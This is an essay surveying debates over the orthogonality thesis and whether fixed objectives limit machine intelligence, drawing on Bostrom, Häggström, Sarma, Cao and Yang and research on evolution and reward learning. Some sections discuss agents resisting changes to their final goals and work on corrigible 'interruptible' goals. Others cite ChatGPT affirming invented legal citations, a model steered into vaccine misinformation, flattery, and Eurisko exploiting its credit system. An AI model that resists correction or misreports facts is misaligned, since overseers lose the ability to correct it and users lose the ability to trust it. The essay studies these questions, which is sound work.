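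Since Bostrom's definition leaves out the choice of ends, somebody who shares Deutsch's view could say that Bostrom has defined the problem away. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives an argument that depends less on definitions. It describes an "oracle", a machine that accurately predicts the consequences of any decision, connected to an AI of ordinary human ability that has some goal G. The AI uses the oracle to predict the results of various actions, then takes the one that best achieves G. The combined system pursues G with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks that such skill is possible only with certain goals must therefore deny that anyone could build the oracle, or explain why its predictions would stop working when used for G.

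The combined system can choose only among actions that its ordinary half generates and submits to the oracle, so it might miss a brilliant plan. But it could also query the oracle for what a team of engineers would propose after ten years of work on the problem, and the engineers would not need to share its goal.

Armstrong also observes that somebody with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands. The threat changes what they are trying to do without changing their intelligence or ability. Similarly, employees take on tasks they would never choose for themselves because they are paid to.

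Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that engineers know how to give a machine a particular goal, or that the machines they build will have stable goals.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent would usually try to keep its final goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. Its subgoals would change routinely as it learned more. Suppose an agent values only paperclips and can make 1,000 a day for ten days. If it switches to the goal of making stamps, it will make no more paperclips. The agent judges the switch by its current goal, so keeping that goal is worth 10,000 paperclips and changing it is worth none. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes the same kind of comparison when it judges a new utility function by the old one.

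The result depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the future. Let sₜ be the state of the world on day t, V₀ the value that the agent's present goal gives to a state, and Vₜ the value given by whatever goal it has on day t. An agent that judges everything by its present goal maximises

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

and will resist any change that reduces this sum. A different agent might judge each day by the goal it has on that day:

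V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

If this agent could make stamps as quickly as paperclips, it would have no reason to prefer either goal. It would do even better by adopting a goal that was already satisfied, such as the sky existing, and giving that an enormous value. Being free to change its goal would therefore leave it with little reason to act.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent that drops its goal does not fail at means-ends reasoning. In one version of their example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. They argue that she never neglected a goal she had, because she was painting on the first day and no longer wanted a blue wall on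 the second. A critic replied in an online discussion of the paper that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue at that moment and knows that pressing the button is necessary.

The critic is right about any agent that cares now about how the wall will look tomorrow, but an agent can have a goal without caring in that way, as Southan and the others argue. In the discussion, Southan accepted that a superintelligent machine might preserve its goals for other reasons, and said that the paper's target was narrower.

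Even Bostrom's agent would sometimes change its final goal. It might do so to avoid storing a complicated one, or because one of its final goals was to become, for example, more compassionate. Engineers may also be able to design goals that an agent has no reason to defend. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as "interruptible" if the possibility of an update through a designated channel never changes which actions are best. Only some fixed goals therefore lead an agent to resist change, and those goals do not obviously make it more or less capable.

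### Can a machine be general without reflecting on its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that Bostrom's definition of intelligence is too narrow for the machines he has in mind. They criticise the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence and escape human control. They argue that the prediction concerns *general intelligence*, like a person's but greater, while the thesis concerns only *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

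A purely instrumental chess program optimises moves on the board and has no information about the world outside the game, so it is no threat to anyone. To become a threat, it would have to reason about that world and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could do this could not also ask whether winning at chess is worth pursuing. People can ask such questions, and sometimes change their goals as a result.

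They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This takes more than following orders, but her aim of winning the war does not change. The example shows that a capable agent must be able to revise its subgoals and see its situation more broadly, and it can do both with a fixed final goal.

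Müller and Cannon consider four ways a superintelligent machine might keep a bizarre goal. They find all four implausible because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. The table sets out the mathematician Olle Häggström's reply to each, from *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021).

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
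|---|---|
| The machine cannot reflect on its goals | No. A superintelligent machine could do so by definition |
| It can reflect but does not | It would sometimes reflect on its final goal, though it is unclear how often |
| It reflects but never revises its goals | Largely true, except in special situations involving other agents |
| It revises its goals but does not act on the new ones | No. An AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

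A machine needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and until it changes goals, that standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will therefore compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to.

An AI can occasionally serve its current goal best by changing it. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read a paperclip maximiser's program and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because that will result in more paperclips.

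Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. On the view they are criticising, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find this distinction arbitrary. Häggström replies that the machine could consider either thought, but need not accept both. Greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "important to this machine", and the machine values only winning at Go, then the claim that some things are more important is also false.

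Müller and Cannon could object that "important" has an objective meaning, independent of what anybody values. Häggström admits that much of his reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but acknowledges that his position is somewhat circular. When a colleague asked why the paperclip maximiser could not come to see that another goal was better, Häggström answered that it would then never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. This answer assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute.

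If Häggström is wrong, highly intelligent machines will change their goals because they have discovered moral truths. Their intelligence would then cause the change, so engineers who wanted a capable machine would not first have to let it choose its aims, though they might be unable to keep those aims fixed.

### Understanding a goal and accepting it

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) also expects a general AI to change its goal as it learns. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can carry out its task without human guidance. Philosophers often use the word for the ability to decide one's own goal or principle of action, which Totschnig calls full autonomy.

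He argues that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. Suppose a machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and turns all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into small bent wires. It is unclear whether these wires are paperclips, since nothing remains for them to clip. A machine that decides they are not would have reason to stop much earlier. Technical definitions don't avoid the problem, because they rely on scientific theories that may be wrong. If someone in the nineteenth century had instructed us to measure the aether, the substance then thought to carry light, we would have to decide whether to abandon the task or work out what they would have wanted had they known modern physics.

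This is a good reason to doubt that a goal written in words will keep a fixed meaning. It applies less well to a score that a computer calculates. AlphaZero's understanding of chess changed greatly as it improved, but the procedure that recorded checkmate did not. When a goal's meaning does shift, it is because the machine has learned more, so full autonomy, as Totschnig understands it, is a result of greater ability.

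Totschnig's other argument is that a general AI would understand that a goal has force only because of some further value it serves, and so would reject any goal it could not justify. But a machine could understand that people expect goals to have a justification without requiring one for its own. An anthropologist can explain why a ritual matters to the people who perform it without feeling obliged to take part. Totschnig's argument works only if this understanding would also motivate the machine. On Jebari and Lundborg's account of desire, learning about the world would not by itself produce that motivation.

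### Norms that an optimiser cannot trade away

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that optimising systems have a different deficiency, which is that norms cannot govern what they do. A *norm* here is a standard such as "do not assert what you lack the evidence for", which applies even in situations that no list of rules anticipated. One of Sarma's examples is the court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were.

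According to Sarma, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and be able to stop altogether when it is about to cross one. An optimiser can do neither, because it reduces everything to a single score and always chooses the highest-scoring option. If accuracy adds 100 points to the score, the optimiser will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.

Whether the system gives up accuracy for satisfaction depends on how much satisfaction is available. If satisfaction can never add more than 50 points, the system will never make that trade, and will choose as though accuracy were non-negotiable. The system can also stop, if stopping is one of its options and scores highest. An optimiser and a norm-governed system do behave differently when outcomes are uncertain. An optimiser counts a 1% chance of losing 100 points as a loss of one point, and will accept it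 for a gain of two. But a doctor who refused to run any risk of harming a patient could never prescribe anything, so a norm-governed system would also need some way to decide which risks are acceptable.

Sarma would not count such a system as norm-governed even if it behaved perfectly, since it would avoid violations only because they score badly. This claim is about why the system acts as it does, which may matter a great deal for who should bear responsibility, but it doesn't show that the system would do worse at any task. Sarma credits optimisation with "extraordinary instrumental power", and says that the same features that provide this power prevent the system from being governed by norms.

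It is also doubtful that the proof covers language models. It applies to systems in which maximising an objective determines every change of internal state, whereas a trained language model need not contain the score it was trained to maximise. Sarma makes a similar distinction for people, whose brains evolved under selection for reproductive success but who do not make decisions by that standard. Invented citations and flattery are failures of performance, and Sarma reasonably argues that penalising each known example won't prevent new ones. However, these failures could come from a poor objective or incomplete training, neither of which would make them unavoidable for every optimiser.

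### Considering, modelling and adopting other goals

Much of this dispute conflates three abilities. An agent can *consider* another goal, weighing the reasons for it. It can *model* an agent with that goal, predicting what that agent would do. Or it can *adopt* the goal and start pursuing it for its own sake.

Many tasks require a machine to represent and reason about aims it does not have. A machine that gives career advice has to compare its users' aims, and one that guards a museum has to work out what a thief would do, without wanting to steal anything. A language model predicts text by people whose aims differ from one another and from the model's training objective. A machine that could not represent other aims would be badly limited in dealing with people.

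Adopting a goal as a subgoal or an assigned task is also common. Language models do it with every new request, perhaps too readily. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes current models as taking their objectives afresh from the latest prompt, which lets hostile users steer them away from their safety rules. In its example, a user says that vaccines cause autism, and the model mentions "debates" instead of giving accurate information. The model would perform better here if it kept to its aim more firmly.

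The case for adopting a new *final* goal is strongest when other agents can read an agent's aims. Suppose a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips could gain 10,000 of them from a joint project, or 15,000 by cheating after its partner had done its share. A partner that foresees the cheating will refuse, and the machine will gain nothing. If the machine first makes keeping its agreements one of its final goals, and lets the partner verify this, it gains 10,000. Bostrom gives this kind of commitment as one reason for an agent to change its goals. A machine that could not do so would lose the deal unless it found another way to bind itself, such as leaving a deposit of 6,000 paperclips that it would forfeit by cheating. Here a fixed final goal can reduce performance as measured by that goal. The machine's designers could also avoid the loss by building in a commitment to keep agreements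 from the start.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult who plays chess with a young child and decides to let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. A machine whose final goal was to win would do this only if it helped it win later. If its final goal were instead to give the child an enjoyable afternoon, it could let the child win without changing that goal, although enjoyment would be much harder to score than checkmate.

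People's needs also change in ways nobody anticipated when setting the goal. A team searching for a treatment for a disease may learn that a vaccine has eradicated it, and turn to something else. A machine with the same goal might keep looking for the treatment indefinitely, and might become extremely good at it. Its work would be useless because its makers' priorities had changed, and they could fix this by giving it another disease to work on.

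## Is human thought itself free of fixed objectives?

A person working on a treatment who learned that nobody needed it any more could move on to something else unprompted. Deutsch and others think machines lack this freedom. The comparison assumes that human aims don't come from anything fixed, but natural selection, which built the human brain, follows one simple rule, and the brain learns partly from reward signals.

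### Natural selection as an optimiser

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ, pass on some of their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Types that leave more offspring become more common. Suppose one individual in a million carries a variant that gives it 1% more offspring than the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so carriers make up half the population after

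ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations

Natural selection does not plan ahead or favour intelligence for its own sake. Yet it produced brains that can prove theorems about infinite sets, an ability very unlikely to have helped our ancestors reproduce. If selection for reproduction was enough to produce open-ended thought, a simple, fixed criterion does not by itself rule out such thought.

Deutsch's own account of human origins lends this argument some support. He thinks selection favoured people who could preserve complicated knowledge by imitating their elders. To copy someone making a fire, for example, a child has to guess why they cut a groove in the wood and put kindling in it, and guessing explanations takes creativity. Deutsch rejects the common assumption that the human brain evolved because innovation was useful, since people very rarely innovated in prehistory. If he is right,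 selection hardly rewarded innovation at all, but still produced minds capable of it.

Deutsch writes that repeating the process by evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world would, if it succeeded, be the most immoral experiment in history because of the suffering involved, though he does not say that it would fail.

### Does selection have a target?

Stanley and Lehman, who doubt that ambitious objectives help a search, regard evolution as a search without an objective. If its objective were reproduction, the first cells would already have met it, as bacteria still do, and that objective would not have directed evolution towards humans.

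The score that selection gives a trait also depends on the surroundings. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, point out that no trait makes an organism fit in every environment, and that an individual is only ever fitter than others in a particular population. Selection can even reduce the average number of offspring. Imagine a population of microbes in which a fraction x release an enzyme that breaks down food for every cell nearby. Making the enzyme has a cost, so suppose that

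offspring of a cell that makes it = 0.5 + 2x

offspring of a cell that doesn't = 1 + 2x

Cells that don't make the enzyme always reproduce more than those that do, so they take over. As the fraction of cells that make the enzyme, x, falls from 1 to 0, the average number of offspring falls from 2.5 to 1, even though selection favours the better reproducers at every stage.

Selection is therefore more like hide-and-seek, in which the reward rule never changed but each team's new strategies created new problems for the other. It does not steadily raise one score, as training a chess program raises its chance of winning.

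The organisms that natural selection produces don't pursue reproduction as a goal either. People use contraception, and some take vows of celibacy, so not everyone is secretly trying to have as many descendants as possible. A training objective can likewise differ from the goals of the system it produces, as with the program that was trained to fetch a coin but learned to run to the wall instead.

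The argument from evolution still supports a narrower claim, that a fixed rule, applied for long enough in a rich and changing world, can produce minds that revise their aims. This doesn't show that a mind with a fixed final goal could think as people do, because selection did not give people such a goal. Nor does it show that a fixed rule is likely to produce human-level thought, since the same rule has applied to all life for billions of years and only one species does advanced mathematics.

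Evolution inside computers has achieved much less. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) discusses Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms compete for resources and evolve. Some become predators or parasites, but such simulations tend to get stuck at a certain level of complexity. The paper argues that this is unavoidable because digital organisms can exploit only the opportunities their programmers built in, such as substances already defined as possible food. A simpler explanation is that these simulated worlds are very small. Removing the walls from hide-and-seek was enough to reduce the number of strategies that emerged, and Avida is far simpler than the Earth.

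### Reward signals in the brain

Selection works over generations, but each brain also learns during its own lifetime. According to an influential theory, cells that release the chemical dopamine signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In the version that AI researchers use, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(s) is the future reward it expected in its previous situation, and V(s′) is the future reward it expects in its new one. The factor γ, usually slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The animal learns by adding a fraction of δ to V(s).

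Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At first it expects nothing, so the prediction error is 1. After many repetitions it expects the juice when it hears the tone, so the error is 0. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is −1. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes the same pattern in dopamine cells. Their activity rises when a reward is better than expected, stays the same when the animal fully predicted it, and falls when an expected reward doesn't come. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the discovery of this match as a landmark, but adds that the theory is "not without controversy".

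It is unclear whether the brain simply maximises one fixed reward, which would make human thought a clear case of general intelligence under a fixed objective. Dopamine cells vary in what they respond to, and a single number does not seem to capture everything they signal. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine is also critical to learning about events that bring no reward.

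How much the brain values something also depends on what the person is trying to do. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* reports four studies in which people picked either the best or the worst item from a set. Their decision speed depended on how well the items suited the task, not on how rewarding the items were. When people were looking for the worst item, the brain's value network responded to a bad item as a good choice, although some brain activity still reflected how rewarding the whole set was.

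People can even learn from rewards they have never seen before. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 people learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a point. In others, the screen first showed two abstract patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct answer made the goal pattern appear. People learned from the patterns even though the patterns had no value outside the experiment, but they learned less well than from points. Their performance fell as the number of different pairs of patterns in a round rose from one to four.

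Molinaro and Collins think people initially hold such a goal in working memory, which leaves less capacity for the task itself. With practice, they may reduce the goal to a simple rule they can apply automatically. A second experiment, in which the goals were shapes that varied in outline, colour and filling, supported this idea. People learned better when one feature identified every goal (for example, all the filled shapes were goals) than when they had to consider all three features together.

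These results suggest that the brain has a fairly stable way of learning from rewards, but can change what counts as a reward from one minute to the next. They don't show that people choose their final goals freely. The participants had agreed to follow instructions, and may have valued the patterns only as a sign that they were doing well.

### Goals that people invent

Children readily set themselves goals that no one has asked them to pursue. In one experiment in *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023), 38 four- and five-year-olds had to fetch pencils in one task and stickers in another. Some pencils were in a cup within easy reach, and others were high on a wall. The stickers were in a box at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet, and a child could walk straight across the path to reach them. Each child did one task after a request for help and the other after an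 invitation to play.

When asked for help, 31 of the 38 children fetched the object the easy way. When invited to play, 25 made the job harder for themselves by reaching for the pencils on the wall, following the spiral to the stickers or adding some other difficulty. One child went round the spiral five times. But once they had set themselves a harder goal, the children pursued it efficiently. All 13 who went for the pencils on the wall reached straight up for them, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout route to the stickers kept to the spiral.

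The researchers had put the spiral there for the children to use, so this experiment doesn't show how inventive people can be. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, gave adults more freedom. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and invented a single-player game with a way of keeping score. The researchers translated 98 of these games into short computer programs that take a record of what a player did and return a score.

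The games combined familiar parts in new ways. Of the 126 kinds of component in the programs, the five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. One participant's game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It scores each candidate with a weighted sum of 89 features, much as Samuel's program scored positions in checkers. To set the weights, the researchers compared the human games with versions they had spoiled by random changes. The program then searched for varied games with high scores. In the preprint of the study, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), 100 people rated a selection without knowing where each game came from. Their ratings did not differ significantly between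 human games and machine games of similar types. They rated machine games of types that no participant had invented as less fun and less human-like.

A program with a fixed objective can therefore invent goals, at least in a small domain. However, the program does not play the games it invents, and the games it scored highest tended to get lower ratings for creativity, probably because its objective favoured typical human games. The study also can't show that every human goal can be written as a program, because participants had to invent games with a score. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

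Useless goals may be valuable because of the thinking they require. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that even a foolish or impossible goal gives people something to test ideas and plans against. The ideas can then spread to people who never shared the goal. For example, someone who tries to cross a room without touching the floor may find a way of balancing furniture that helps with reaching a high shelf.

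Holton, Niv and O'Reilly observe in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people often cling to goals they have chosen, even when this seems irrational. They suggest that persistence saves mental effort, protects a plan from distractions and keeps people motivated when rewards are far off.

The claim that the children had a fixed objective of having fun cannot be tested if the only evidence that an activity was fun is that a child chose it, because the claim would then fit any choice. People do have drives that they did not choose, including hunger, fear of pain and curiosity. These drives influence which goals people invent but do not determine them in detail. For example, nothing in a child's drives specifies five laps of a spiral. A machine with a fixed reward for learning could likewise invent goals that its designers never specified.

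### Uses that nobody can list

Some biologists and philosophers think that people differ from machines more fundamentally, because living things can do what no algorithm can. Roli and colleagues base their argument on *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. For example, an engine block is meant to power a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts.

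According to Roli and colleagues, nobody could list all such uses in advance, because new goals and circumstances keep creating more of them. One use also does not follow from another, since an object can be heavy enough to hold down paper without having hard corners. They argue that an algorithm can only make deductions from categories that its programmers supplied, explicitly or implicitly. It could deduce that an engine block will crack a coconut if it already had the rule that hard, sharp corners break breakable things, and the facts that the block has such corners and coconuts are breakable. But in their view, it would not have discovered anything new. They conclude that algorithms can never be generally intelligent in the way organisms are.

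The usual reply is that a program can recognise uses without having a list of them. For example, a camera's designers choose its pixels in advance, but if it has a million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has about 2.4 million digits. Those images can show objects and uses that the designers never thought of, and a system that learns from the images can form its own categories. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* similarly says that learning systems are known for achieving their goals in ways that no one predicted.

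Robots have done this on a small scale. The robot in *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020) explored its surroundings and built its own list of affordances, such as being able to push an object with its body. In most runs it found 12, including some that its designers had not intended but that were still valid.

Roli and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They say that a learning system's discoveries are already implicit in its algorithm, its training data and the score its designers chose. But the seekers in hide-and-seek learned to ride on boxes, which surprised the researchers who had built the simulation. If this was not a real discovery because the simulation's rules allowed it, then cracking a coconut on an engine block was not one either, because the laws of physics allowed it. The same would be true of every use people have ever found for an object.

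Their argument is stronger for problems that take several steps. A robot moving at random might knock an engine block onto its side without any sign that this was progress towards opening a coconut. Roli and colleagues think that only luck could get it through a long series of such steps. This is a real difficulty, similar to that of the deceptive mazes, where a robot's score gave it no useful guidance. But a person who knew nothing about hard objects would also have to rely on luck. People can reject most bad plans without trying them because they know how objects behave, and a machine can learn to predict consequences too.

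Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm has no affordances because it does not want anything. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems differ because they manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so food matters to it in a way that nothing matters to a chess program. On this view, an organism's most basic standard for judging an action is whether it keeps the organism alive.

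This may explain how the first goals arose. However, a bacterium cannot decide that survival is unimportant, so its basic standard is as fixed as a chess program's, although the two standards come from different sources. A robot told to open coconuts can also search for a hard object, whether or not coconuts matter to it. Roli and colleagues accept that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities".

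### Deciding what is relevant

In a broader argument, Jaeger and colleagues distinguish a "small world", in which every problem is well defined, from the "large world" that organisms live in, where clues are scarce and often misleading. Before an organism can reason about a problem, it has to work out which features of its situation matter. They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this ability, which they call *relevance realization*.

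Suppose a fire alarm goes off during a game of chess. A human player realises that the alarm matters more than the game, but a chess program does not, because it only receives information about the game. This limit comes from the program's inputs and training. A system with a microphone, trained on more than chess, could learn that alarms usually matter more than games. It would not need a formula for relevance that worked in every situation. People don't have one either, and they often overlook important things and worry about unimportant ones.

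Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance realization to natural selection, because an organism plays competing strategies against one another and keeps adjusting the balance. They think the process is not algorithmic, because an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it all shape one another, and none comes first. But circular influence alone does not make a process non-algorithmic, since a computer can update each part in turn, as the hide-and-seek simulation did with its two teams.

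They might answer that simulating a process is different from carrying it out, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But a simulated calculator gives real answers, and noticing that an alarm matters is more like calculating than raining, because a simulation that notices it can warn people just as well. Jaeger has kept his position as AI has advanced. On the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026), he discusses the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

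### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that minds exceed machines relies on Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths. The philosopher J. R. Lucas put it forward in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

Let F be a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, together with rules that a computer can follow. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F could prove G, then G would be false, and a calculation could show that it was false. A consistent F cannot prove a sentence that a calculation could show to be false. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means G is true.

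Suppose F captures everything a certain mathematician can establish. The mathematician can follow the reasoning above and see that G is true, but F cannot prove G. F therefore does not capture everything the mathematician can establish. Since the same argument applies to any F, Lucas and Penrose concluded that no machine can match a human mind.

The standard reply is that the reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. People can be confident of this for simple axioms, but a system that captured a whole human mind would be so complicated that perhaps nobody could tell whether it was consistent. People are also poor judges of consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he thought were sound, until Bertrand Russell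 found a contradiction in them in 1902.

People also seem to face limits of the same kind. For example, Lucas cannot assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this does not make them more intelligent than Lucas. Turing made the related point in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines.

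### Thinking as computation

The arguments about affordances, relevance and Gödel's theorem apply to every algorithm, including one that can rewrite its goals. Even if they were sound, they would therefore not show that fixed objectives are what limits machines.

Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation, so he rejects their conclusion, and his case against fixed goals does not rely on them. In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, so no thought or feeling needs special hardware. He considers somebody born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and chemical levels could replace it.

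Jaeger and colleagues reject the premise that everything in nature is computable. They point out that the theory of computation began as a model of a person carrying out a routine procedure, and argue that applying it to brains confuses a model with what it represents. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't identify anything a brain can do that a computer cannot. If Deutsch is right, there is no such ability, and a machine could in principle think in every way people do.

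Deutsch is willing to assume that an AGI's program is deterministic, so that its starting state and inputs settle everything it will ever think, but he rules out a fixed standard of success. Even on his view, then, a mind can follow fixed rules while its aims change. The human brain may be an example, since it follows unchanging laws of physics while its owner takes up and abandons goals.

Deutsch's universality argument concerns which programs a machine could run, not how people might discover them. An ordinary laptop is universal in his sense, but it will not think like a person unless somebody supplies a program that does. The argument doesn't show whether training a machine on a fixed score would find that program, so it neither supports nor refutes his objection to training an AGI on a testable objective.

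It is also a poor guide to skill. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time could follow Stockfish's instructions and make the same moves. But at one position a minute, the person would need about 133 years to examine the 70 million positions that Stockfish examined each second against AlphaZero. Without a computer's help, they would run out of time in a game before making a move. Deutsch would say that people can use a computer to think faster, though Patel doubts that human memory and speed are so easy to expand.

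## Can optimisation produce new concepts and questions as well as answers?

Deutsch thinks people differ from today's AI because they create new explanations, not because they think faster. A machine could answer every question people gave it without ever forming a concept that let them ask new ones. The strongest current version of the originality claim is that optimising systems are limited in this way.

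*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes between searching within a frame and changing it. A frame consists of the concepts available for describing solutions, the solutions allowed and the test they must pass. Someone who knows only positive numbers can search forever without solving x + 5 = 3, but the equation is easy for someone who knows about negative numbers. Cao and Yang think today's AI is very good at searching within frames that people supply but rarely decides that a frame needs to change.

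They identify two obstacles. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for later use, rather than recombining existing ones. The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its benefits may appear only later.

### When a new concept is worth having

Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to a task f that a system can find within its search budget, and let L′(f) be the length once the system has a new concept, π. If the system can't find a solution, the length counts as infinite. Cao and Yang call the concept *generative* for a family of tasks if it meets two conditions. The first is that it saves more than it costs:

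L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

Here L(π) is the length of the concept's definition, and each sum runs over the whole family. The second condition is that some tasks that had no reachable solution now have one.

Suppose a definition takes 200 symbols and shortens each solution from 50 symbols to 10. Over 100 tasks, the total falls from 5,000 symbols to 1,200, including the definition. Over four tasks, it rises from 200 to 240, so the concept isn't worth defining.

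Shorter solutions are also easier to find. A system that tries every string of symbols in order of length, using ten symbols and at most a trillion attempts, will never reach a solution 20 symbols long. If a new concept adds an eleventh symbol but shortens the solution to eight symbols, the system will find it within about 240 million attempts.

Taken literally, the two conditions don't fit together well. If the system couldn't solve one of the tasks before, the right-hand side of the first condition is infinite. Any finite definition then passes, however long, provided the system can now solve every task in the family. Applying the first condition only to tasks the system could already solve would remove the problem.

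The conditions measure a concept by a fixed standard, which is how much it helps with a given family of tasks. An optimiser whose score covers the whole family can therefore score higher by inventing useful concepts. The program DreamCoder does this on a small scale. It solves programming tasks and saves fragments that recur in its solutions as functions to use in later tasks. Cao and Yang accept that this is a limited form of concept creation, but point out that DreamCoder works in a formal language, on a fixed range of tasks, with an evaluator that people supplied.

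They propose a harder test, which is whether a model that has never encountered mathematics would form the concept of number by itself after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, and then reuse it. They say that no current system does this, and that models get their concepts from their training data. That description fits language models better than AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Schut's team found patterns in its network that were uncommon in human play, and grandmasters appeared to learn from them. AlphaZero formed these patterns while training on one fixed objective, though it never named them or applied them outside chess.

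### Judging a concept before its uses exist

The verifier gap has a practical form and a deeper one. In the practical form, people know what success would look like, but checking for it is slow. Everyone knows what a successful drug would do, for example, but testing one may take years, so a system can't easily learn quickly from its mistakes. In the deeper form, nobody can yet state the problems that will make a concept valuable, because stating them requires the concept. Cao and Yang give entropy, gene and algorithm as examples, and say these concepts mattered not only because they improved an existing measure of success.

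Entropy is a doubtful example of a concept that a fixed standard would reject. Rudolf Clausius named it in 1865, in a theory of heat that had grown out of the study of steam engines. It helped to explain how much work an engine could do, which people already wanted to know. Nobody then could have foreseen its use in measuring information, but the concept was already useful enough to keep. A fixed standard can therefore preserve a concept long enough for people to discover other uses, as long as the concept has some early benefit. The verifier gap is a more serious obstacle for concepts that are useless at first.

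Letting a system judge its own concepts has problems too. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built two programs that searched for interesting ideas. The Automated Mathematician made small changes to short programs that represented mathematical concepts, following rules about what was worth exploring. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise those rules. According to Cao and Yang, some of Eurisko's rules came to exploit the system for giving credit. Lenat later concluded that much of the Automated Mathematician's apparent inventiveness came from its programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics.

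### Four levels of innovation

Cao and Yang rank systems by how much of the frame they can change.

| Level | Concepts | Test of success | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fixed | outside the system, with no automatic feedback loop | ordinary chatbots |
| 1 | fixed | fixed, with repeated feedback | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| 2 | the system can add some | still supplied by people | DreamCoder, automated research assistants |
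| 3 | the system invents, keeps and reuses them across fields | the system can revise it | none |

They place today's best-known discoveries mainly at levels 0 and 1, and argue that larger models or longer searches won't be enough to reach level 3. They treat the Red Queen Gödel Machine as a partial exception among the self-modifying systems, because its evaluators evolve.

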